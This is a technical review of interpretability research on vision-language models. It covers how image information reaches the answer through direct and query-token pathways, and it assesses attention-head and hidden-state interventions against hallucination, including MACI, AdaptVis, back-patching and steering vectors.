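In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) found evidence that the last token takes information directly from the object's image tokens. They asked LLaVA-1.5 100 hand-picked questions such as "What is on the bed?" and started each answer with "It is a", so that the next word had to name the object. They then blocked the last token's access to the image tokens covering the object and the tokens next to them. The model kept 67% of its performance when they blocked access in all layers and 82% when they blocked it only in the middle-to-late layers. Blocking it in the first ten layers had almost no effect. They also tested an earlier suggestion that the model first summarises the picture in the bottom row of image tokens, but stopping that row from reading the rest of the picture made no difference.

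Neo and colleagues concluded that the model extracts the object's identity from the image tokens in the middle to late layers. But the model kept two thirds of its performance without that access, so it often had another source, possibly the query tokens or image tokens further from the object, which the last token could still attend to.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied four LLaVA models on six types of question, with an average of about 920 examples per type. The models answered nearly all of these correctly. The researchers blocked some tokens' access to others in a window of nine layers at a time and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct word. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has 40 layers, blocking the last token's access to the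 question lowered that probability by up to 30%. Blocking its access to the image had a slight effect on one type of question and almost none on the others. A relative fall of 30% could take a probability from 0.9 to 0.63 without changing the answer, so these figures aren't comparable with lost accuracy.

Blocking the question's access to the image had the largest effect. It lowered the probability by about 60% on average in the first few layers, and by about another 21% around layer 10 on four of the six types. Zhang and colleagues then separated the patches showing objects mentioned in the question from the rest of the picture. The rest of the picture mattered more in the first few layers, and the mentioned objects mattered more around layer 10. They concluded that the question tokens first receive information about the overall scene, then about the relevant objects, and pass the result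 to the last token in the middle layers.

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, studied whole descriptions instead of single words. They had InternVL2-76B describe 80 photographs, blocked different connections, and used a language model as a judge to compare the objects in each new description with those in the description produced without blocking. The resulting F1 score was only about 0.8 even for blocks that hardly changed anything, because the judge didn't always identify objects consistently.

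When the generated words had no direct access to the image in any layer, the score was 0.4. The descriptions still had the main subject but lost details and gained errors. One description of pigeons around a bagel and a plastic spoon mentioned the pigeons but not the bagel or the spoon, and another called an officer's white cap black. Although the query was only "describe the image", its tokens had evidently stored a rough account of the picture. In a separate test, Kaduri and colleagues saved these query tokens and used them to answer new yes/no questions about the same image. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 85% for the full model. Adding the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention raised it to 81%.

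Blocking the query tokens' access to the image reduced the score to zero, although the generated words could still access the image directly. Kaduri and colleagues took this to confirm that the query tokens hold an essential summary. But the model's output was an apology for being unable to describe images, which contained no objects to score. The query tokens may also carry the signal that there is a picture to describe. If so, blocking their access would stop the model from using its direct access, and the zero score wouldn't show that all the visual information goes through them.

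### Both pathways in one model

Salazar and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment on the same tasks, mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B. The table combines their results. In the second column, all query tokens carry the donor picture and compete with the original image. The next two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after blocking in every layer. For the last column, they replaced the image with random noise and patched in query-token states from a normal run.

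| Task | Answers following the patched query tokens | Image → last token blocked | Image → query blocked | Accuracy with a noise image and patched query tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Recognition, photographs | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 | 81.9% |
| Relations, shapes | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 100% |
| Relations, photographs | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 | 94.9% |
| Localization, shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
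| Localization, photographs | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 | 95.8% |

The second column shows that the pathway depends on the task. For questions about what an object is, the answer almost always matched the image tokens, even though every query token carried evidence for a different object. For questions about where one object is relative to another, the answer almost always matched the query tokens. The layer-by-layer results are consistent with this. In the recognition task, patching the image tokens had an effect through most of the network, while patching the query tokens had no effect at any layer. In the relations task, information moved from the image tokens to the query tokens and then to the last token.

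The model used the direct pathway to locate drawn shapes and the text-mediated one to locate objects in photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that this is because a drawing has only one object in it, whereas in a photograph the model may first have to find the object that the question names. They didn't test this explanation, for example by adding distracting shapes to the drawings. It would also fit the colour conflicts described earlier, because naming the colour of a single object is close to recognition, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues could usually flip the answer by replacing only the image tokens' states.

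The pattern held in the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, although on drawn relations only 79.5% of the 8B model's answers followed the query tokens. Rewording the question didn't change the dominant pathway, nor did starting the model's answer with a phrase such as "The dog is located at the". The exception was the list of permitted answers described earlier, which gave the query tokens a substantial effect on recognition in the middle layers.

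This helps explain the earlier disagreement. Neo and colleagues asked open questions about what an object was, and Qwen3-VL used the direct pathway for that task. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types included the possible answers, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", and others required the model to compare two objects. They saw slight direct reading on only one type, an open question about a single object.

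Models also differ in how well they perform without the direct pathway, even on the same task. To test recognition in photographs, Salazar and colleagues used Neo and colleagues' questions, with the same "It is a" at the start of the answer. Qwen3-VL-4B lost no accuracy when they stopped the last token from attending to any of the image. In Neo and colleagues' experiment, LLaVA-1.5 had lost a third of its performance when only the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours were blocked. Salazar and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5, but they report its knockout results only for other pictures.

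### Needed, used or enough

The first row of the table shows how misleading a single test can be. From the knockouts alone, a researcher would conclude that Qwen3-VL needs neither the direct pathway nor the text-mediated one to recognise shapes. From the noise experiment alone, they would conclude that the model relies entirely on the query tokens, since those were enough for perfect accuracy. But when both sources were intact and disagreed, the model's answer matched the image tokens every time.

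Knockout tests whether a connection is necessary. Patching between two real images tests which states the model uses in normal operation, and patching into a run with a corrupted image tests whether some states are sufficient without competing information. Knockout is enough to decide whether image tokens can be discarded to save computation, because that depends only on whether the model works without them. Changing an answer requires patching between real images to find which states to edit. Editing the query tokens in a recognition task would probably fail, however much information they contain, because the model doesn't use them while it has the image.

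Text-only language models also compensate when researchers disable a component, but usually only in part. Salazar and colleagues describe almost complete rerouting and call the text-mediated pathway a fallback. Their figures suggest that another pathway can also compensate when the text-mediated one is cut. On drawn relations, 98% of answers followed the query tokens, yet cutting those tokens off from the image lowered accuracy by only 10.5 points. On photographs, the same cut left accuracy at about 50%, compared with 26% for a model given no image.

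The direct pathway can even lower accuracy. In InternVL3.5-4B, blocking it raised accuracy on one set of localization questions from 27.6% to 41.2%. Methods that increase the last token's attention to the image act on this pathway, so on some tasks they could fail to improve accuracy or even reduce it.

Results for LLaVA-1.5-7B show that a connection can be necessary without being the main route for the answer. In patching tests, the model followed the same overall pattern as Qwen3-VL, using the direct pathway for recognition, except that it used the text-mediated pathway for localization in drawings too. Yet blocking the query tokens' access to the image reduced its recognition of drawn shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score with no image. The knockout can't distinguish between two possible explanations: the query tokens may need information from the image before the last token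 can find the right information there, or the block may push their states so far from normal that later layers can't use them.

The results also depend on the scoring method. On drawn localization, the noise experiment gave 100% accuracy but a restoration score of only 0.08. Salazar and colleagues calculated accuracy by choosing the most probable of "top", "bottom", "left" and "right", while the restoration score depends on the probability of the right word among all words. The query tokens distinguished the four directions perfectly, but when any word was allowed, the patched model output "center" for 399 of the 400 drawings. It also output "center" for 184 of them in a normal run, so the wording of the task is partly responsible.

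The type of corruption also changes the result. On photographs, query tokens recovered 81.9% of recognition answers when the corrupted image was noise and 91.7% when it was plain black or white. The model doesn't receive either kind of image in ordinary use, so results that depend on corrupted images need to be checked with pairs of real ones.

The word "direct" also slightly overstates the evidence. Besides the image and the question, the input includes markers for the start and end of the image and of each speaker's turn. Salazar and colleagues left these markers out of both groups and never patched or blocked them. They suggest that the markers could explain why performance fell so little, by at most 1.6 points on any of the three tasks, when they cut the last token off from the query. If so, the markers might also carry some information in recognition from the image tokens to the last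 token, bypassing the question. Serra and colleagues had already found that Chameleon and Emu3 send most visual information through one such marker. Blocking the direct and text-mediated pathways at the same time would show how much information still passes through the markers.

This may explain why Kaduri and colleagues saw a total failure where Salazar and colleagues saw a partial one. Kaduri and colleagues' query group had 60 tokens, far more than "describe the image" needs, so it probably included most of the markers and standing instructions. If so, they closed a route that Salazar and colleagues left open.

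These experiments all work with large groups of tokens and don't identify which attention heads or feed-forward networks carry the information. An engineer who knows that relations go through the query tokens can tell which connections to examine, but still has hundreds of heads to choose from. The evidence is also limited to open-weight models.

For correcting errors, the more serious gap is that the routes were traced only from correct answers. Zhang and colleagues selected questions that the models got right, and paired patching requires the model to answer correctly for both pictures. When a model calls the blue banana yellow, these routes therefore can't show whether information about the blue took its usual route and was outweighed by the prior, or stopped partway.

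### Videos, long answers and follow-up questions

Work on video gives some support to the finding that listed answers draw visual information into the text. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave two 7B models a video and two descriptions in Italian, one of which had a wrong detail. In one pair, a girl is upset by either a cockroach or a loud noise. The researchers then blocked different parts of the text from accessing the video, in all layers.

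The video raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on questions about causes from 62% to 81%. Blocking the video from all the text in the prompt lowered accuracy by 15.5 points. Blocking it from only the instruction, "Choose the correct description", lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and blocking it from the response raised accuracy slightly. Most of the useful information therefore entered the text through the descriptions. Results were similar for LLaVA-OneVision and for questions about where things were. Within the descriptions, nouns were among the words most affected in both models.

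Testa and colleagues used only knockout, so their results show which access the models needed, but the models may have used a direct pathway and switched to another when it was blocked. On questions about the order of events, both models scored below chance, at 43% and 44%, and chose the correct description only 13% and 17% of the time when it contained "while". A preference for certain wordings probably explains much of this, so it is difficult to draw conclusions about the route from these questions.

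The main limit on Salazar and colleagues' conclusions is that they come from single-word answers. A question about a dog's position determines what information the query tokens collect, and a one-word answer needs nothing else. A long answer may need details that the question did not specify, as Kaduri and colleagues' missing bagel suggests. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by blocking the image at different points while Qwen2.5-VL-32B was answering.

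When the model gave only a final count of objects, blocking its access to the image after it had processed the question did not reduce its accuracy. When it reasoned step by step first, the same block did. On drawn scenes, a block that began after 32 words or word pieces reduced accuracy about two thirds as much as one at the start, and a block that began after 64 had only a small effect. The block had no effect when the model was told to reason but had to answer immediately, so the instruction alone did not cause the drop. On photographs, the step-by-step answers depended on the image for longer than the immediate ones but were no more accurate, even when the image stayed available.

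Osaka and colleagues also tested follow-up questions. They first asked the model which quarter of a picture contained the only yellow star, and it correctly replied "lower left". They then asked how many green objects were in that quarter. Blocking the image during the second answer reduced accuracy when the first reply gave only the location, but the loss almost disappeared when the reply also listed the colours of the objects in that quarter. A reply of the same length that listed only their shapes didn't have this effect, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

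The model also relies less on the image after writing the colours down for itself. Before it had done so, replacing the stored image states with those of another picture moved its answer towards that picture's count. Afterwards, the swap had less effect. This is a paired test as well as a knockout, so it is better evidence that the model stops relying on the image once the facts are in the text. Even with the same text so far, the model's reliance on the image could still differ between runs, depending on whether it had been able to see the image while processing the question. InternVL3-14B showed several of the same patterns, though less clearly with follow-up questions.

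The right time to intervene during an answer therefore depends on what the model has already written. A correction to the image tokens would have to come before the model states the wrong colour, because that text then becomes evidence for the mistake. The same results are also a reason to keep image tokens after the first reply in a conversation, even when that reply was correct.

### Which image tokens matter

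The route begins at the image tokens, and several methods assume that the important ones are those covering the object in question. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) challenge this in *Where To Look?*. They first tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. After adding noise to the picture, they restored one token at a time inside the vision encoder and measured how much of the original score came back, using the same kind of fraction as the restoration score. If the object's tokens mattered most, recovery should have been highest for tokens that overlapped the object. Across 100 examples, the correlation between recovery and overlap was 0.062. In six larger vision-language models, it stayed below 0.1.

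Some of the gap comes from how Kumar S and colleagues measured overlap. They divided the area shared by the patch and the object's bounding box by the total area the two cover. A patch that lies entirely inside a box 20 times its size therefore scores only 0.05. In one of their main examples, a token with an overlap of 0.049 restored 72% of the score, and its patch could have been entirely inside the object's box. The measure also gives lower values for large objects than for small ones, which would weaken a correlation across pictures. They did find influential tokens with no overlap, so the effect isn't only an artefact, but they call the evidence from the larger models preliminary.

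Restoring a single token in a noisy picture also tests whether that token is sufficient, and an object that spans a dozen tokens may need most of them. Neo and colleagues ran the opposite test on LLaVA-1.5 by replacing tokens in a clean picture with an average token. Replacing the tokens that covered a small object, about 13 on average, removed the object from the model's description in 33% of cases. Replacing the immediate neighbours as well, about 33 tokens in total, removed it in 72%. Replacing 40 random tokens removed it in 2%. The information was near the object, but much of it was just outside the outline, where the encoder had mixed it into neighbouring patches. An edit that follows the object's exact shape would miss that part.

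## Adjusting attention heads while the model answers

Researchers narrow a route down to the attention heads behind an error by patching one head at a time and measuring how much each patch changes the answer. They can then change those heads, or the attention weights inside them, while the model runs.

### Scoring one head at a time

*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to questions with a false premise. For example, a picture shows a cat on a sofa, but the question refers to the dog on the sofa. Many models answer as if the dog were there. The misleading information is in the question itself, unlike in the banana case.

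Each picture has a conflict question, which contains the false premise, and a clean question, which doesn't. Jiang and colleagues run the model on both, then repeat the conflict question with one head's output replaced by its output from the clean run. They measure the model's preference for the wrong answer as

$$A(x)=\log p(y_h\mid x)-\log p(y_f\mid x)$$

where $y_h$ is the word that the false premise implies ("dog") and $y_f$ is the correct word ("cat"). The importance of head $i$ in layer $l$ is the average amount by which patching it lowers this preference:

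$$I_{l,i}=\operatorname{mean}\Big[A(x_{\text{conflict}})-A\big(x_{\text{conflict}}^{\,\text{head }(l,i)\text{ patched}}\big)\Big]$$

If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "cat" 0.2, its preference for "dog" is $\ln(0.6/0.2) = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. If patching a head changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.25, the preference falls to $\ln(0.5/0.25) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and the head's score on this question is the drop, 0.41. A positive score means the head's usual output contributes to the hallucination, and a negative score means it counteracts it.

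Scoring every head this way takes a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues averaged over 256 training examples, which would mean about 86,000 patched runs for the 336 heads of Qwen2-VL-2B. A common shortcut estimates the patch's effect by multiplying the change in a head's output by $G$, the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that output. One backward pass provides the gradients for all heads. The estimate is least reliable for large changes, so researchers often use it only to rank heads.

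### Heads that follow a false premise

Jiang and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In all five, the total driving score was higher than the total resisting score, by a factor of 1.51 on average. The top five heads accounted for 27.2% of the total resisting score but 14.0% of the total driving score. Jiang and colleagues conclude that many heads push the model towards the false premise while a few resist it.

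The first of these results would be expected if the effects of single heads simply added up. The scores would then sum to roughly the difference between the conflict run and the clean run, which should be positive because a misleading question makes the misleading answer more likely. The driving scores would therefore have to outweigh the resisting ones. Head effects don't add up exactly, but the imbalance may still reflect the questions more than the models. This argument doesn't explain why resistance is concentrated in a few heads.

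The ablation test is stronger evidence. On 500 new examples, setting the driving heads' output to zero lowered the hallucination rate in every model, while zeroing the resisting heads raised it. Zeroing the same number of random heads had little effect. However, the random heads came from all layers, while the driving heads are mostly in the middle and later ones, so drawing the random heads from the same layers as the driving heads would have been a stricter control.

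Jiang and colleagues found the driving heads using questions with false premises about objects, but removing these heads from LLaVA-NeXT also reduced hallucinations about attributes from 65.4% to 33.0% and about relations from 67.7% to 47.7%. In Qwen3-VL, removing the driving heads reduced hallucinations about relations by only 3.2 percentage points.

Their intervention, MACI, zeroes driving heads only when it detects a conflict. A probe uses the average output of 40 resisting heads at the last token to estimate whether the question contradicts the picture. If the estimate passes a threshold, MACI zeroes 30 to 64 driving heads, depending on the model. The probe's AUC on object conflicts was 0.89–0.95. The researchers chose the heads, the probe and the threshold without using the test examples. The table gives percentages before and after the intervention.

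| Model | Answers that follow the false premise | Accuracy on clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 → 24.1 | 78.2 → 77.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5 → 26.4 | 74.7 → 74.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4 → 26.2 | 71.9 → 70.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 → 46.8 | 73.5 → 68.8 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4 → 67.6 | 63.4 → 56.9 |

MACI reduced hallucinations more than the four other methods did in every model. In Qwen2.5-VL, a contrastive decoding method came close, at 25.1%, but lowered accuracy on clean questions to 69.1%. On a second benchmark, without retraining, MACI lowered the hallucination rate by 7.9 points on average.

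The newer Qwen models gained least, partly because they followed fewer false premises to begin with. The hallucination rate counts answers that accept the false premise, so it misses answers that reject the premise but are still wrong. When a language model rated answer quality from 0 to 4, the average did not rise for any of the five models. The measured side effects also depend on the judge. With a second language model as judge, clean accuracy fell by 2.2 points instead of 0.1 in Qwen3-VL, and by 1.5 instead of 6.5 in LLaVA-7B.

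The opposite strategy is to amplify useful heads. *Attention in Space* (2026) reports that several families of vision-language models have few heads specialised for spatial tasks. Emphasising these heads raised accuracy, and removing them lowered it.

### What changing a weight does

Removing a head also removes whatever it contributes to other answers. A milder edit changes how the head divides its attention. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the part of a head that determines where it attends from the part that determines what it copies. Changing the attention weights affects only where the head attends. If a head copies the banana's shape, making it attend more to the banana will give the model more information about shape but none about colour.

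Many edits are meant to increase attention to the image. *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that for short questions, image tokens made up about 90% of LLaVA-1.5's input but received only about 10% of the attention when the model produced its first word.

To compare the edits, suppose one head at the last token can attend to four positions: a marker at the start of the input, a word of the question, a patch showing the banana and a patch of background. Their scores before the softmax are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 31.2, so the banana patch gets $2.7/31.2 = 0.09$ of the attention. The table gives the rounded weights after each edit.

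| Edit | Start marker | Question word | Banana | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Add $\ln 2$ to both image scores | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Multiply both image scores by 2 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Multiply both image scores by 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Move half of the marker's weight to the image | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Halve the text's contribution after the softmax | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

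Adding the same amount to both image scores gives the picture more attention, but the banana still gets 2.7 times as much as the background. Multiplying the scores by 2 raises that ratio to 7.4, which concentrates attention on the banana. Multiplying them by 0.5 lowers the ratio to 1.6, which spreads attention more evenly across the picture.

Multiplying the image scores also changes the picture's total share of attention, and the direction depends on the sign of the scores. Here, doubling them raises the share from 12% to 23%, but if they had been −1 and −2, doubling would have lowered it from 1.8% to 0.6%. An edit meant to focus a model on an object could therefore reduce its attention to the picture as a whole.

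The start marker in this example is an attention sink, a token that attracts a lot of attention but carries little content. Text-only language models also have such sinks at the start of the input. Moving weight from the sink to the picture leaves the question's weight unchanged, which helps when the question's tokens hold visual information. But a head that attends mostly to the sink adds little to the hidden state, which may sometimes be the correct behavior, and redistribution would make it add something from the picture even then.

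Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, make their edit after the softmax. A head's output is a weighted sum, so it splits exactly into a part from the image tokens and a part from the text tokens. They keep the first and shrink the second:

$$\tilde o = o_{\text{image}} + g\,o_{\text{text}},\qquad 0\le g\le 1$$

The method adjusts only heads whose text and image parts push the answer in opposite directions, which it estimates with the gradient shortcut. It suppresses the text part most strongly where that part supports the current answer and the image part opposes it. The paper reports fewer hallucinations on five benchmarks, with a modest increase in computation.

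The method could bias answers to yes/no questions towards "no". For these questions, Cheng and colleagues define the score as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so the method applies its strong suppression when the picture supports "no" and the text supports "yes", and only mild suppression in the opposite case. If a model answers "yes" too often, this asymmetry could improve its results even if the model makes no better use of the picture.

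The text part also includes everything the head reads from the query tokens. Salazar and colleagues found that these tokens carry most of the visual information when the question is about spatial relations, so suppressing them could remove the evidence the method is meant to protect.

### Using confidence to sharpen or spread attention

Chen and colleagues tested several edits on WhatsUp, a benchmark that asks where objects are, such as whether a mug is on or under a table. First they added a constant to all the image scores at the last token. As they increased the constant, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 60.3% to 56.7% on one set of pictures and from 73.1% to 70.9% on another.

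Next they multiplied the scores instead. Values above 1 helped on photographs with complex scenes, while values below 1 usually helped on the controlled pictures, which show two objects against a clean background. The model was also more confident and more accurate about "left" and "right" than about "on" and "under". Chen and colleagues took low confidence as a sign that the model was attending to the wrong places. Their method, AdaptVis, uses the probability $C$ of the model's original answer to choose the multiplier:

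$$\alpha=\begin{cases}\alpha_1<1 & \text{if } C<\beta\quad\text{(spread the attention)}\\ \alpha_2>1 & \text{if } C>\beta\quad\text{(sharpen it)}\end{cases}$$

The multiplier applies to the last token's attention to the image in every head and every layer. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after applying it. VSR is a separate benchmark of yes/no questions about spatial relations.

| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6 |
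|---|---|---|
| Controlled A | 60.3 → 84.9 | 48.2 → 98.2 |
| Controlled B | 73.1 → 83.8 | 63.0 → 73.4 |
| COCO, one object | 53.0 → 53.6 | 59.7 → 63.1 |
| COCO, two objects | 58.2 → 59.9 | 41.8 → 47.7 |
| Visual Genome, one object | 35.9 → 42.7 | 31.6 → 35.2 |
| Visual Genome, two objects | 40.8 → 48.1 | 7.3 → 17.2 |
| VSR | 62.4 → 65.0 | 58.8 → 62.7 |

LLaVA-1.6 gained 50 points on Controlled A, but little of that gain came from the confidence rule, because a single multiplier for all questions already reached 97.0%. The rule mattered much more for LLaVA-1.5, which reached only 64.5% on the same pictures with a single multiplier.

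The 98.2% accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the model's results on sets of related pictures. Controlled A contains sets of four pictures with the same objects in different arrangements, and the model answered all four questions correctly in only 57.0% of sets. If 1.8% of answers are wrong and each picture belongs to one set, at most about 7% of the sets can contain an error. Sets that lost pictures to the validation sample might explain the difference.

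The 7.3% baseline on Visual Genome is well below the 17% expected from random guessing among six options. Scoring requires an exact match, so some of the improvement there may come from the model answering in the expected format more often.

The gains depend heavily on tuning. Chen and colleagues chose the two multipliers and the threshold separately for each dataset, using a labelled sample of its pictures. When they used one setting for four of the datasets, LLaVA-1.5's gain of 24.6 points on Controlled A disappeared, and its gains on the other three were between 0.6 and 3.4 points. A deployed system receives a mixture of pictures and questions, so the single-setting results are a better guide to its likely gains.

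### Whether too little attention is the fault

Extra attention to the image made LLaVA-1.5 worse, so the 10% share may not be the reason models ignore pictures. The amount of attention on the image also predicted correct answers less well than the probability of the answer did.

The location of the attention looks more promising. Chen and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5's attention at the last token with an object detector's boxes around the relevant objects. On Controlled A, the overlap at layer 17 separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.95. The relationship was weaker on other datasets, which they attribute largely to mistakes by the detector. But the model answers "left" and "right" questions better than "on" and "under" questions, and their boxes are laid out differently, so the overlap may partly reflect the spatial relation in the question. Comparing correct and wrong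 answers within a single relation would remove this problem.

Cheng and colleagues point out that a head's attention to the picture doesn't measure how much the picture contributes to the answer. That contribution also depends on what the head copies and how later layers use it, so even a small attention weight can be enough to affect the answer. Results from Jiang and colleagues are consistent with this. One of the methods compared with MACI, which selects heads by their attention statistics, left Qwen2.5-VL's hallucination rate almost unchanged and cut its accuracy on clean questions from 78.2% to 63.5%. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the way they choose heads may not explain the difference in results.

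Low attention from the last token to the picture may be normal for questions about relations, since the query tokens already hold the visual information. Increasing attention to the picture then takes weight away from those tokens, which would explain why adding a constant failed on WhatsUp, where many questions are about relations.

This makes the success of AdaptVis harder to explain, since AdaptVis also changes only the last token's attention to the image. The direct pathway may still contribute something, and spreading the attention may improve that contribution. Alternatively, the edit may shift the model's preference among the answer words. Chen and colleagues found that lower multipliers improved accuracy on "on" and "under", while higher ones improved it on "left" and "right". With a threshold tuned on the same kind of pictures, such a shift could raise accuracy without improving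 the model's use of the image. Applying the edit to blank images would help separate the two explanations, because if the answers shifted in the same way, the picture could not be the cause.

Other research locates the spatial problem elsewhere. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) finds that models attach an object's position to the hidden state of the word that names it, which fits the text-mediated pathway. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) attributes spatial errors partly to image vectors so large that they mask position signals, and reports that rescaling them improves spatial reasoning. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision–Language Models* traces most of the spatial information to the vision encoder, which distributes it over all the image tokens, including those for the background. If so, sharpening attention around the objects could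 discard some of that information.

### Moving visual information between layers

Some interventions leave the attention weights unchanged and give a layer information from another layer. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, used patching to choose the layers. For each of 500 photographs, they asked the model whether an object that was in the picture was present, and recorded the probability of "yes". They then added noise to the whole picture and restored the output of one component at a time, for one group of tokens and one layer. A component's recovery rate is the fraction of the lost probability that returned, calculated in the same way as the restoration score.

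In LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, restoring the last token's attention output in the middle layers had a strong effect. The last token's attention to the object, in both the picture and the question, also rose sharply around layer 15 of 32. Li and colleagues conclude that these layers combine the visual and textual evidence. The attention output mixes information from all earlier tokens, so restoring it doesn't show whether the visual evidence came directly from the picture or through the query tokens.

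Their intervention records the last token's attention output $a^{(k)}$ in the layers with the highest recovery rates $R_k$ and adds it to the attention output of selected later layers:

$$\tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)}+\lambda\sum_{k<l} R_k\,a^{(k)}$$

Li and colleagues rescale the result to the length of the original $a^{(l)}$, so only its direction changes, and do the same with the feed-forward outputs. Because each layer adds to the hidden state, $a^{(k)}$ is already in it when the model reaches layer $l$. The injection therefore gives the middle layers' output more influence over the answer without adding new information. They report improvements in five models on five benchmarks, with no loss of speed.

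The tracing questions were all about objects that were in the picture, so a component that pushes towards "yes" regardless of the picture could get a high recovery rate. Amplifying that component would increase object hallucination. The reported benchmark gains suggest that this isn't the main effect, but tracing with absent objects as well would distinguish components that carry visual evidence from those that favour one answer. If the middle layers have already misread the picture, the method strengthens the mistake.

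Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, move information from later layers to earlier ones. They began with the observation that models often do better when a task is given as text rather than as an image. Qwen2-VL-7B solved 99.2% of simple sums written as text but 67.6% of sums shown in a picture. They tested three models on five such tasks, including counting and identifying the order of coloured objects.

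For each task, Nikankin and colleagues used a version of the gradient shortcut to find a small set of heads and feed-forward neurons that accounted for over 80% of the model's performance. The model used mostly different components for the text and picture versions of a task. Swapping the components that processed the question or produced the answer between versions reduced performance only slightly, but swapping those that processed the picture and its text equivalent reduced it to the level of random components. The two versions therefore differed mainly in how the model processed the picture or text that came before the question.

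The image tokens' hidden states did gradually become more similar to those of the equivalent text. But this happened mostly in later layers, after the query tokens had read from them. Nikankin and colleagues corrected the timing with back-patching, which takes two runs:

1. Run the model normally and save the image tokens' hidden states from one or more later layers.
2. Run it again, and overwrite the image tokens' states in earlier layers with the saved ones.

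Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap between pictures and text. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard benchmark of questions about photographs, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.2% in Qwen2-VL-7B, from 62.2% to 66.2% in Pixtral-12B and from 65.7% to 70.3% in Gemma-3-12B.

The second run gives the image tokens extra processing, which might itself improve accuracy. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text versions of the tasks, where the states were already in textual form. The gains were smaller than with images in about 79% of cases, so the textual form of the states probably explains part of the improvement. Factual recall was the main exception. Repeating the procedure usually reduced accuracy.

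These gains are probably also overstated. Nikankin and colleagues tried many combinations of source and destination layers and reported the best one for each model and task, but did not describe using a separate set of images to choose it. Some tasks had only a few hundred images, so the best of many settings could look good partly by luck. The best layers also varied widely. In Gemma-3, counting worked best when states were moved from around layer 36 to layer 5, and the colour-order task when they were moved from layer 34 to layer 24. The diagnosis explains why earlier layers should benefit, but the layers were still chosen by search.

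Back-patching has an advantage over edits at the last token because it changes the image states that both the query tokens and the last token attend to, so it can work on either pathway. It comes close to intervening on the step from image to query, but while it improves the image information the query tokens receive, it doesn't directly control how much they attend to it.

Jiang and colleagues cite Intervene-All-Paths, a method that sorts pathways into image-to-text and text-to-text. Several teams, including Salazar and colleagues, have blocked the query tokens' attention to the image, but blocking can only show whether a model needs that connection. A more specific test would apply the multiplier from AdaptVis to this attention, then compare the result with the same edit at the last token. If the text-mediated pathway carries the answer to questions about relations, the edit to the query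 tokens should have the larger effect on those questions. It should have little effect on questions about what an object is.

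## Steering hidden states to reduce hallucination

Steering changes the hidden states instead of the attention weights, usually by adding a vector computed beforehand from examples. Adding the vector takes almost no extra computation at run time. It is harder to find a vector that represents visual evidence and little else, and to decide where and how strongly to add it.

### Building and adding a vector

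The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect two sets of runs that differ in one property, such as the same pictures with accurate captions and with captions that mention absent objects.
2. Save the hidden states at layer $\ell$ and subtract the average of one set from the average of the other.
3. Choose the layer, the token positions and the strength $\alpha$, using examples that won't appear in the final test.
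4. Add the vector while the model answers.

$$v_\ell=\operatorname{mean}\big(h_\ell^{\text{accurate}}\big)-\operatorname{mean}\big(h_\ell^{\text{hallucinated}}\big),\qquad h'_\ell=h_\ell+\alpha\,v_\ell$$

Averaging cancels whatever varies at random between examples, such as one picture's beach and another's kitchen, but not a difference that runs through the whole set. If the inaccurate captions are also longer, the vector will partly represent length, and steering may reduce hallucination just by shortening the captions. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, lists an intervention of the same size in a random direction as a useful control. If that reduces hallucination just as much, the benefit comes from disturbing the model and not from the chosen direction.

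A two-dimensional example shows why the steering strength must be chosen carefully. Suppose a hidden state is a pair $(x, y)$, the score for "blue" is $0.5x + y$, the score for "yellow" is $x$, and the steering direction is $(0, 1)$. There are two pictures, one of a blue banana and one of a yellow banana.

| Picture and state | No steering | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
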